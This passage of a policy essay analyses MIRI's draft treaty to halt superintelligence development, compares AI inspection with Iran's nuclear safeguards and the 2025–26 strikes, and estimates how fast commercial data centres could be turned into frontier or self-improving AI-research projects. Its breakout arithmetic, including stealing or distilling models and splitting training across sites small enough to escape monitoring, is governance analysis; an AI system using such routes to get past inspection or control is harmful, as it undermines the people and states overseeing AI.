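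The treaty would also hold back useful AI. New general-purpose models would usually be weaker than the ones people already had, so companies would keep selling the old ones with small updates. Scher and colleagues concede that the world would lose beneficial AI capabilities, that the United States would give up its lead, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies these losses. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand and expects better AI to cure diseases could accept all their reasoning about uncertainty and still want a much higher limit.

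### Objections and replies

One objection to a fixed limit on FLOPs is that it gets weaker as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The prohibited level is 100 times the free level, so a free run would match what now takes 10²⁴ FLOPs after a little over four years at the slow rate, or less than 14 months at the fast rate. Progress can also jump. Scher and colleagues mention an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

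Scher and colleagues reply that officials could lower the thresholds, and that this problem is why the agreement restricts research. Officials couldn't keep lowering the thresholds forever, because inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible, so the agreement depends on the research ban.

Scher guesses that a ban with credible enforcement, possibly including prison sentences, would cut frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If research fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold improvement in efficiency would take about 42 years at the slow rate and about 11 years at the fast one. That would be a long delay, but the threat of prison deters only people, so the assumption may not hold if AI systems do most of the research.

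Others object to any ban on research. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the draft came out, Scher (2025) answers that the idea is "only a little crazy". Governments already restrict research on biological and chemical weapons. Since 1946, American law has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, though Scher acknowledges that the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. Scher and colleagues add that they dislike the ban but see no alternative, and hope to keep it narrow enough to do little harm outside AI.

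The precedents show that a government can ban research, but these bans mostly concern weapons. Better training algorithms would also help the biologists and climate scientists whose work the drafters want to leave free, so banning research on them may do more damage outside AI than the drafters hope. Compliance would also be hard to check. Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify the research ban, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews and sting operations, but in his talk he called verification one of the plan's weak points. He is somewhat reassured that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI.

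States that doubt the danger may refuse to sign. Scher and colleagues agree that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025. MIRI replies that political will often seems to be missing until a crisis or public pressure creates it. It suggests that the two governments start with joint commitments and chip tracking, then add secure channels and advance notice of large training runs, and only then negotiate limits. The governments' planned dialogue and incident channel would fit the early steps. Scher and colleagues also think that a government unconcerned about losing control of AI might want a halt for other reasons, such as preventing mass unemployment.

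Even a worried government might refuse to let foreign inspectors into its military data centres. Barnett replies that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust, and that leaders may accept such inspections again if the alternative is a race to catastrophe.

Scher's main argument for signing is that cheating gains nothing, because a superintelligence outside human control, unlike a nuclear arsenal, would kill its builders along with everyone else. This should persuade a government that expects to lose control, but one that expects to keep it would be giving up a possible strategic monopoly by signing. The coalition could put pressure on a smaller power that refused, but it would not exist if the United States or China refused.

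### What happens to violators, and what compliance earns

A state accused of breaking the rules would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Other members could then impose sanctions or visa bans, or go to the United Nations Security Council. As a last resort, Article XII authorizes "Protective Actions", including hacking, chip seizures and military strikes. Any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build a superintelligence in violation of the agreement may take these actions, even against a state that never signed. The other members would agree not to retaliate.

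This resembles the upper part of the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but the draft also requires the attacker to announce which activities and sites it is targeting and what would make it stop, and to stop once those conditions are met. The attacker can delay the announcement until security permits, so covert sabotage could still leave the victim uncertain for a while. Even so, the draft comes much closer to the assurance that Schelling thought every threat needs.

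Article II makes violations easier to prove by treating any unauthorized AI development beyond the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose. Inspectors can count FLOPs more easily than they can discover intentions. But a company that trained a translation model beyond those limits without permission would be in the same legal category as a secret superintelligence project, and would have to rely for protection on the rule that Protective Actions be necessary and proportionate.

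A state that complies may own large clusters of AI chips and, in most cases, buy more chips from other members. The coalition would normally refuse to sell chips to outsiders. To leave, a state must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. It can still be attacked afterwards if it pursues superintelligence.

Compliance also gives a state some legal protection, because Article XII allows attacks only on credible evidence of a violation. Under MAIM, a rival could attack because it believed a project was too risky. However, the protection is weak between the United States and China. Neither needs the council's permission to attack. The council reviews the attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the attacker could block any finding against itself. Either country could also block a short-notice inspection of a suspected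 site on its own territory.

Meanwhile, each side would have gathered its chips into a limited number of data centres and sent the technical body a list of their locations, updated at least every 90 days and shared with the other side. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in this because concentrated chips are easier to disable if their owner cheats, but a rival could disable them just as easily if it wrongly doubted that the owner had complied.

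## Iran's nuclear programme: a civilian right, breakout time and attacks on inspected sites

Iran's nuclear programme is the best-documented case of a dual-use technology under both inspection and threat of attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the "ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". Iran had declared its main nuclear plants to international inspectors, much as MIRI's draft would have states declare their data centres. Israel and the United States bombed several of those plants in June 2025. Either inspection failed to protect Iran, or Iran had already lost its claim to protection by breaking the rules. Which of these is true matters to any state that might open its AI projects to inspectors in the hope that rivals will leave them alone.

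### The right to a dual-use technology

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, check their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognizes their "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they keep that promise.

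Enrichment makes this bargain ambiguous because the same centrifuges can produce both reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and gas centrifuges raise that share by spinning a uranium gas at high speed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), power reactors typically use uranium enriched to less than 5%, some research reactors use 20%, and weapons use about 90%.

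Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't mention enrichment. Iran told the IAEA in June 2025 that the treaty does not prohibit enrichment to 60%. That is true of the text, but American governments have long denied that the treaty gives anyone a right to enrich. The rules for Iran have also changed. In 2006 the UN Security Council ordered it to suspend enrichment, and a 2015 agreement allowed enrichment within limits. Britain, France and Germany restored the order to suspend enrichment in September 2025, a step that Iran, Russia and China reject. So even with a treaty, a state can be forbidden to do work that its rivals previously tolerated.

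### Keeping count of uranium

The IAEA calls its checks safeguards, and they work much like a bank audit. The state declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Operators record every batch that enters or leaves, and inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg, receives 200 kg and ships 300 kg, it should hold 400 kg. If inspectors find only 390 kg, either someone has taken 10 kg or the measurements are wrong.

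Small gaps in accounting for nuclear material are unavoidable, so the IAEA judges whether a gap matters by using the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or more), this is 25 kg of uranium-235. Inspectors look for a state taking this much, whether all at once or a little at a time. An advisory group proposed such figures in 1977 only as provisional guidelines, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, but the agency has used them ever since.

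Inspectors also have to notice a diversion early enough for others to respond. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready would need one to three weeks to turn compounds of highly enriched uranium into bomb parts, and three to twelve months if it started from low-enriched uranium. The agency therefore aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month.

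An audit of this kind covers only what a state has declared, so it can miss a secret programme, as happened in Iraq. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that was almost ready to run. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the reactor was under safeguards, but Israel argued that Iraq meant to use it to make plutonium for bombs. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack and called it a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. Iraq then turned to secret uranium enrichment, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians disagree about whether Saddam Hussein would have sought a bomb anyway, but after the attack he had little reason to pursue one at a declared site.

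In 1997 the IAEA responded to such failures with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, including undeclared ones. The agency can conclude that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the country has both a protocol and ordinary safeguards in force. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and has applied it only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021.

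### How to calculate breakout time

For uranium, breakout time usually means the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. It depends on how many centrifuges the state has, how good they are, and how much enriched uranium it already holds and at what enrichment level. Engineers measure the work of enrichment in separative work units. The table gives rough figures for producing 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90% enrichment in an idealized plant.

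| Starting material | Work still to do (units) | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 5,400 | 0% |
| 5% enriched | 1,200 | 78% |
| 20% enriched | 260 | 95% |
| 60% enriched | 60 | 99% |

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early, because the centrifuges have to remove a large amount of uranium-238 before the mixture reaches even 5% uranium-235. A state with a large stock of reactor fuel has therefore already done over three quarters of the enrichment work for a bomb, while making only material that also has a civilian use.

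Breakout time is then the remaining work divided by the centrifuges' rate of work. The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers let Iran enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. If each does about 0.9 units a year, together they do about 4,550. Iran could also keep 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%, which contains about 203 kg of uranium and would save roughly 950 of the 5,400 units. That leaves about 4,450 units, or a little under a year's work. American officials used a similar estimate in the negotiations and aimed for a breakout time of at least a year.

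People who used the one-year figure knew it had limits. It assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, although American analysts thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. Some of the agreement's restrictions were also due to start expiring in January 2026, after which breakout time would have shrunk even if everyone had complied.

### From a year to less than a week

The Congressional Research Service reports an estimate that Iran's breakout time was two to three months before the agreement. Iran's compliance raised it to a year. In May 2018 Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement, and a year later Iran began to exceed the limits step by step. By March 2022 an American official put breakout time at as little as one week. KEYT reported that Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in early 2023 that it was about 12 days, down from about 12 months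 in 2018. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated it at "probably less than one week".

Iran had begun enriching to 60% in April 2021 and had installed much better centrifuges. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) counts about 1,220 advanced IR-6 centrifuges operating at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. If each did five units of enrichment work a year, together they could do about 17 a day. The 60 units needed to go from 60% to weapons grade would then take under four days, not counting the time to reconnect the machines.

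In December 2024, Iran also began feeding one set of centrifuges at Fordow with uranium enriched to 20% instead of 5%. The product was still enriched to 60%, but output rose to over 34 kg a month, which contains most of a significant quantity. Inspectors saw and reported the change. Iran did not have to build anything new, so AI proposals that count only hardware could miss a similar increase in capability.

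Returning to the agreement's limits would not have fully restored Iran's earlier breakout time. State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that it would have grown but stayed below a year, because Iranian engineers had learned to run better centrifuges. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* also distinguishes steps Iran could reverse, such as removing centrifuges, from knowledge it would keep.

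Inspection got worse as breakout time fell. Under the 2015 agreement, inspectors could visit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow every day if they asked. Iran ended that access in February 2021 and had the agreement's monitoring equipment removed in 2022. Inspectors still came regularly under the older safeguards, but their agency aims to detect a diversion within a month, which is too slow to reliably catch a breakout that takes less than a week.

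After a breakout of about a week, Iran would still have had to turn the uranium into metal, shape it and build a working device around it. In 2022 an American official estimated that this would take about a year, while General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, said in 2023 that it would take "several months". A rival might therefore have had time to act after noticing the breakout, if it could find the material.

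### What inspectors had found by June 2025

The IAEA had investigated four undeclared locations in Iran and found man-made uranium particles at three of them. Iran blamed sabotage for the contamination. At the end of May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a secret, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared material. But it found "no credible indications" that such a programme was continuing, a point that the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* stresses. American intelligence agencies had also stated that year that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

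Since 2021, inspectors had been unable to track how many centrifuges Iran was making, and the agency believed it could never fill that gap in its knowledge. On 12 June, its Board of Governors found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The Board added that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material.

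On the same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began its bombing campaign that day. The United States joined the campaign on 22 June, attacking three nuclear sites.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes what happened to Iran's 22 declared facilities. The June attacks affected seven that held nuclear material, all of which enrich uranium, convert it or make it into fuel. They also damaged an unfinished heavy-water reactor, and Iran later reported an attack on the new Isfahan plant. The other 13, including the Bushehr power station, several research reactors and a laboratory for medical isotopes, were unharmed.

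So the attackers did distinguish between facilities, apparently by how much each could contribute to a bomb rather than by whether inspectors could visit it. They had another reason to avoid Bushehr, since bombing a working reactor could spread radiation across the Gulf. The distinction became less clear in the second war, which began in February 2026. Iran reported that the Bushehr site was attacked four times, and satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor.

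### What the attacks did to inspection

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July 2025 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes the talks that followed. Iran wanted the agency to request visits to undamaged sites case by case, and to negotiate separately over damaged ones. The agency replied that Iran could not suspend its obligations under any circumstances. The two sides agreed on procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran declared them void in November, on the day the agency's Board passed another resolution demanding information.

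The most serious loss is that the IAEA can no longer tell how much uranium enriched to up to 60% Iran has or where it is, though it believes the stock is still in the country. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg when the bombing began, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. The estimated stock could contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The attacks wrecked the plants that made the material and ended the checks that would have shown whether someone was moving it. In February 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of it, and the agency could only write to Iran and ask for access.

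Trump insisted that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme, while the Pentagon estimated that they had set it back by one to two years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. The United States and Israel attacked again eight months after the first strikes, and Trump's stated aims again included preventing an Iranian bomb, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026).

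The second war was much larger, and had killed 3,636 Iranians by early April and 18 American soldiers by mid-September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026). In a June memorandum, Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons, and both sides agreed to discuss enrichment and the stockpile. The arrangement collapsed within weeks over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. This is discouraging for Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison, because preemption in Iran has so far taken repeated attacks and many lives. Sabotaging a data centre might do less harm, but a rival that kept its engineers and models could also start again.

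By November 2026 large-scale fighting had mostly stopped, but RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) reports no real progress towards peace. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that Bushehr was the only site inspectors visited in the latest quarter. Inspectors still don't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is, or whether it holds nuclear material. On 21 November, Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that talks with Washington had stalled over the stockpile.

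Iran says monitoring talks cannot proceed while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The United States and its European allies call this stonewalling. Iran's refusal breaches its obligations, but it is also a fairly predictable result of the bombing, since a full report on where the uranium is would also help anyone choosing targets.

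### Did inspection fail, or had compliance lapsed?

*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, reports the argument by Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect. A good deal supports his argument. Inspectors had been at Natanz and Fordow about two weeks before the attacks, had weighed nearly all of the 60% uranium, and had no evidence of a current weapons programme. Resolutions by the IAEA's member states treat any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities as a violation of the UN Charter. The Board had called on Iran to remedy its failures only a day before Israel attacked, which left no time to do so.

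The other reading is that Iran had stopped complying years earlier. It had stopped applying the Additional Protocol, removed monitoring equipment, and refused to give early notice of new plants, though every other country with significant nuclear activities and a similar safeguards agreement gives it. Iran can answer that the United States abandoned the 2015 agreement first. That excuses some of what Iran did, but not its failure to explain the uranium particles, because its ordinary safeguards agreement dates from 1974 and didn't depend on American participation.

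The second reading is right about Iran's record, but it probably doesn't explain the attack. The Board's finding was mainly about old, undeclared material. The more urgent danger was the 60% stockpile and the centrifuges that could enrich it further, most of which inspectors could see. Even if Iran had accounted for all the old material, it would still have been less than a week from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Inspection can establish how close a state is to the forbidden result, but if the state is very close, the inspectors' report may make a rival more afraid.

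The 2015 agreement dealt with this by combining inspection with limits that kept Iran at a distance from a weapon. No known attack hit an Iranian nuclear site while Iran observed those limits, from January 2016 to May 2019. This is mild evidence that the combination protects sites better than inspection alone. But that period lasted little more than three years, and Israel may have held back mainly because the United States, its closest ally, had signed the agreement.

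The attackers had also not promised Iran safety in return for compliance. Israel belongs to neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the 2015 agreement. *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit* (Kerr and Katzman, 2018) describes how the agreement exchanged nuclear limits for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew that relief while Iran was still within the limits. Iran therefore had some reason to doubt that compliance would bring what others had promised, which is the central problem in Pauly's work on coercion. To avoid this problem, an AI agreement would have to include an explicit promise by every state able to attack that it will not do so.

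### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nuclear accounting works because uranium can't be copied. If someone removes 25 kg from a plant, the plant has 25 kg less, and inspectors can detect the loss by weighing what remains. Copying an AI model leaves the original intact, so an audit of the original would show nothing missing. AI also has no equivalent of the significant quantity, the agreed amount of nuclear material at which inspectors can no longer rule out that a state could build a bomb. MIRI's FLOP limits are an attempt to set one, but better algorithms keep reducing the compute each capability requires. Iran's better centrifuges similarly reduced the time needed to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, though the significant quantity stayed at 25 kg of uranium-235.

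AI projects may be easier to sabotage physically than Iran's nuclear programme. Iran could hide canisters of uranium in tunnels, but the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out. However, attacks destroy buildings more readily than knowledge. The Arms Control Association makes this point about Iran's weapons research, and it applies at least as well to an AI laboratory whose staff remember how they trained their last model.

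Iran is also not a superpower, and it has no nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It still disrupted the world's oil supply, and the price of a barrel rose from about $72 on the eve of the second war to $118 a month later. China or the United States could retaliate far more severely, so each is better protected than Iran was, whether or not it complies with any limits. An attack on either would also be more dangerous for the same reason.

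A superpower would also lose more by complying than Iran would have. Iran's only nuclear power station runs on Russian fuel, so Iran could have given up enrichment without losing any electricity. A country that gave up frontier AI would lose tools that its companies, hospitals and armed forces already use, and it would want a much more reliable promise of safety than Iran received.

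## Commercial data centres: how quickly could tolerated computing become a frontier project?

Consumer services are the only AI work that *Superintelligence Strategy* explicitly calls acceptable, so any exemption would have to cover the data centres that run them. These are growing fast, and Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, expect the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or 2% of American GDP. If an owner could switch such a site to a forbidden project within days, rivals would find it hard to keep a promise to leave it alone.

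The most widely used AI chips can handle both training and inference, because both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. To answer a customer, the chips pass the question through the model's parameters and produce the reply one token at a time. Training also passes text through the parameters, but the chips then measure how wrong the output is and work backwards to adjust the parameters. This takes more memory and more traffic between chips than inference does.

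The balance between serving users and doing research and training can also shift quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), about half of OpenAI's computing power that year went to serving around a billion users, and the rest to research and training. Research had taken a larger share in 2024.

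### From chatbot to frontier model in six steps

A company that serves customers could decide to train a frontier model in secret, or its government could order it to. How long this would take depends on what the company already has.

| Step | Quick if | Slow if |
|---|---|---|
| Free the chips | The company controls them and can turn customers away | Many firms rent them under contract |
| Network them | Engineers built the site for training | The site lacks fast links between thousands of chips |
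| Obtain data and code | The staff have trained such a model before | They start from nothing, or have to steal both |
| Train | The cluster is large | The cluster is small |
| Post-train (teach the raw model to follow instructions, reason and use tools) | They can reuse earlier exercises | They want skills that no model has yet |
| Deploy | The training chips can run the finished model | The plan needs many more copies than the chips can run |

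A company might be able to start a frontier project without taking any chips from customers. OpenAI's chip fleet roughly quadrupled in 2025, or grew about 12% a month. If OpenAI kept up that pace, two weeks of new chips would be enough for a 100,000-chip cluster, with no noticeable slowdown for chatbot users.

The network is a more promising obstacle to conversion. One copy of a model usually fits on a few servers, so a site that only answers questions doesn't need high-speed links between all its chips. A state that wanted rivals to tolerate its serving sites could omit those links, or buy chips designed only for inference. Converting a site to training would then require rebuilding part of it, which might take months and would be easier to notice. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists whether today's inference chips could also train models as an open question,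 so buying them may not reliably prevent conversion.

Barnett and Scher argue that deterrence by sabotage is stable only if states can detect and respond to dangerous AI development faster than any one country can break out. That leaves two ways to make it more stable. States could let one another see more of their AI development, or they could slow breakout by dismantling data centres and chip plants, as navies scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Companies are currently building more of these facilities, so stability would have to come mainly from greater transparency.

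### How long the training takes

This estimate assumes that one H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieves 40% of that rate, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At that rate, 100,000 chips perform 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. They would reach 10²⁴ FLOPs, the limit for new models in MIRI's draft treaty, in 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours. The last column of the table shows the time for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of.

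| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOPs | 10²⁶ FLOPs | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | 2,500 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 145 days |
| 130,000 | 5 hours | 22 days | 111 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 14 days |

The third row is about the size of Alibaba's Zhangbei data centre in January 2026, and the last row is close to the largest American sites. Epoch AI projected that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 and that Meta's Prometheus would reach a million in October. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

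A developer who trained with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to multiply, could halve every time in the table. Epoch's method notes for *Largest AI Data Center* assume 8-bit numbers and so count an H100 at almost 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. The faster rate also explains most of the difference from MIRI's draft, under which 16 chips would need only two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

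But the table covers only the final run. Epoch estimates that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, so a newcomer would need much longer than the table suggests. An experienced laboratory has already done many of those experiments in its ordinary commercial work, and might need little more time than the final run takes. A cloud company and a frontier laboratory could therefore have identical data centres but very different breakout times.

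An inspector who came once a month, about as often as the IAEA aims to check for missing highly enriched uranium, could miss a whole run of 10²⁶ FLOPs at the 100,000-chip site and about ten such runs at the million-chip site. A limit of 10²⁴ would need continuous monitoring, because a large site would pass it within hours, before a foreign government could decide how to respond. Electricity use might give some warning of a switch to training, since Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* estimates that answering users' queries takes about half the power of a training facility. But a popular new product could also make a site's power use jump.

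### What better algorithms do to the numbers

The table leaves out progress in algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 10 each year. It puts an 80% chance on a factor between 2 and 50 and warns that the evidence is poor.

Training a model that now needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs would take 145 days at a site with 100,000 chips. A year from now, training an equally capable model at the same site would take about 14 days by the author's best guess, 72 days if algorithmic progress is slow, and 3 days if it is fast. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates an even higher rate of progress, based on the models that matched an existing level of ability with the least computation. That estimate is relevant to a state trying to catch up.

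If algorithms became ten times as efficient each year, then after one year 16 chips would need six months instead of five years to match a training run that uses 10²⁴ FLOPs today. That probably overstates the danger from small sites, because Epoch reports evidence that some of the most important improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In one comparison, the transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOPs and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

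Breakout time depends on whether rivals fear a lead or a fixed level of ability. Epoch finds that frontier training runs grow about fivefold each year, while the largest site, doubling every seven months, grows about 3.3-fold. At those rates, the largest site needs about 1.5 times as long each year to complete a new frontier run. This is close to the 1.4-fold yearly increase in run length reported in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. So the time a state needs to overtake everyone may be growing slowly while the time it needs to build any particular dangerous model shrinks fast. The time to build a particular model seems more relevant to loss of control or an automated researcher, because neither danger depends on how far ahead the builder is.

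### The shortcut that needs no large training run

A company that already serves a strong model could use its inference chips to run that model on AI research, without first training a new one. The model would write code, run experiments and look for better algorithms. This is the intelligence recursion that the 2025 proposal treats as a target, and it could begin at a site used only for inference.

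A rough calculation shows that this would take little of the fleet. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and needs two operations per parameter. Suppose also that a chip does useful work 10% of the time, and so performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That share is lower than in training because inference spends more time waiting for memory. Each chip then produces 10¹⁴ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 500 tokens a second, enough to run ten AI agents that each write 50 tokens a second.

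If half of OpenAI's chips were serving customers at the end of 2025, that half amounted to about 870,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run 8.7 million agents under these assumptions. One per cent of those chips could run 87,000 agents around the clock. Customers would not notice the loss of 1%, and spy satellites probably would not detect it. Hendrycks and colleagues imagined fewer agents, but much faster ones.

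The 87,000 agents wouldn't match the output of 87,000 human researchers. OpenAI's agents still fail at many research tasks that take a person a few hours. The 87,000 agents would also need chips for their experiments. If the most useful improvements show up only at large scale, those experiments would have to be large, which would give rivals something to detect.

It is uncertain whether such research would accelerate itself. Economists of AI estimate how much software progress a given increase in research effort yields. If that number is above 1, each round of improvement makes the next one faster, and if it is below 1, the acceleration dies out. Epoch reports that existing estimates fall on both sides of 1. A rival would therefore have to decide whether to attack without knowing whether the project it feared could succeed.

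If a state froze the number of its inference chips at an agreed level, this workforce would still grow each year, because AI needs fewer operations over time to solve a given problem. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks this decline and points out that its pace would limit how fast AI labour could grow if computing power stopped growing.

This is a serious problem for the exemption. Even if an inspector could prove that a site runs only inference, that would not show whether the model was helping customers with their tax returns or designing its successor. The exemption would have to depend on what people ask the model to do, which companies and their customers treat as confidential.

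### Stolen models and scattered sites

Theft shortens breakout even more, because a thief who copies a finished model can skip the data, the training and the post-training. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about 13 minutes. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so the same small cluster that needs five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOPs could run the stolen model that day.

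Barnett and Scher judge that AI companies fall far short of the security they would need against a determined state. Better security would remove this route, but they point out that deterrence by sabotage works only if companies are secure enough to keep out terrorists and open enough for rival states to observe and interfere with them. It's hard to imagine a company aiming for that combination.

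A rival can also distil a model instead of stealing it, by training its own model on the other's answers. Epoch cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's abilities using 3% of its training computation. If that ratio held for a model of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, 100,000 chips could finish the copy in about four days. It may well not hold, since DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards. Even if it did, a slightly worse copy would help a laggard catch up without giving it dominance.

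A developer could also spread one training run over several sites that each look too small to worry about. Epoch notes that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 both trained across multiple clusters. Ten sites of 100,000 chips would take about four days to reach 10²⁶ FLOPs, even if the distance between them reduced their speed by a quarter. A promise to spare every site below some size would protect all ten parts of such a frontier project.

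Outsiders would have to count a country's chips, and nobody outside government can yet do so with confidence. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Intelligence agencies presumably see more. The count would also have to extend beyond the leading laboratories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI accounted for 20% to 30% of the total at the end of 2025, and its guess for Google's and Meta's laboratories is about another 15%. On these figures, more than half of the world's AI chips were used for other work, such as recommending videos, and many of them could in principle be moved to a frontier project.

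### How governments treat civilian computing now

Washington already treats some commercial computing as strategic. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese laboratories had been able to use Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access completely.

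The rule applies to whoever uses the computing power, which is sensible because a rented chip can easily switch from serving models to training them. It also relies on licences instead of threats, so a mistake would cost a company money rather than start a war. But it may reduce what Washington can see, because a Chinese laboratory leaves records with a foreign provider when it rents chips abroad but not when it builds its own data centre at home.

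Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, explains American suspicion by arguing that no large data centre in China is purely commercial. Any Chinese company can serve as an instrument of the state, he says, because a 2017 law compels organizations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, and because the government wants civilian AI advances to reach the army. He concedes that practical friction slows this down.

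A Chinese planner could say much the same about American data centres. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, points out that the Pentagon's cloud and command networks use the same commercial power and servers as industry. It concludes that the boundary between civilian computing and military command "has effectively vanished". Fortune (2026) reports a similar view from David Deptula, a retired American air force general, who calls data "a strategic asset" that will connect the Pentagon's missiles, aircraft and drones. If both governments accept this reasoning about each other, neither can exempt a data centre on the grounds that it is commercial.

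### A proposal to plan for strikes, and a Chinese reply

In August 2026, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank where Remler also works, considered how the United States might stop China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that the US government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene. One option the report raises is military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, including preventive strikes before the system exists.

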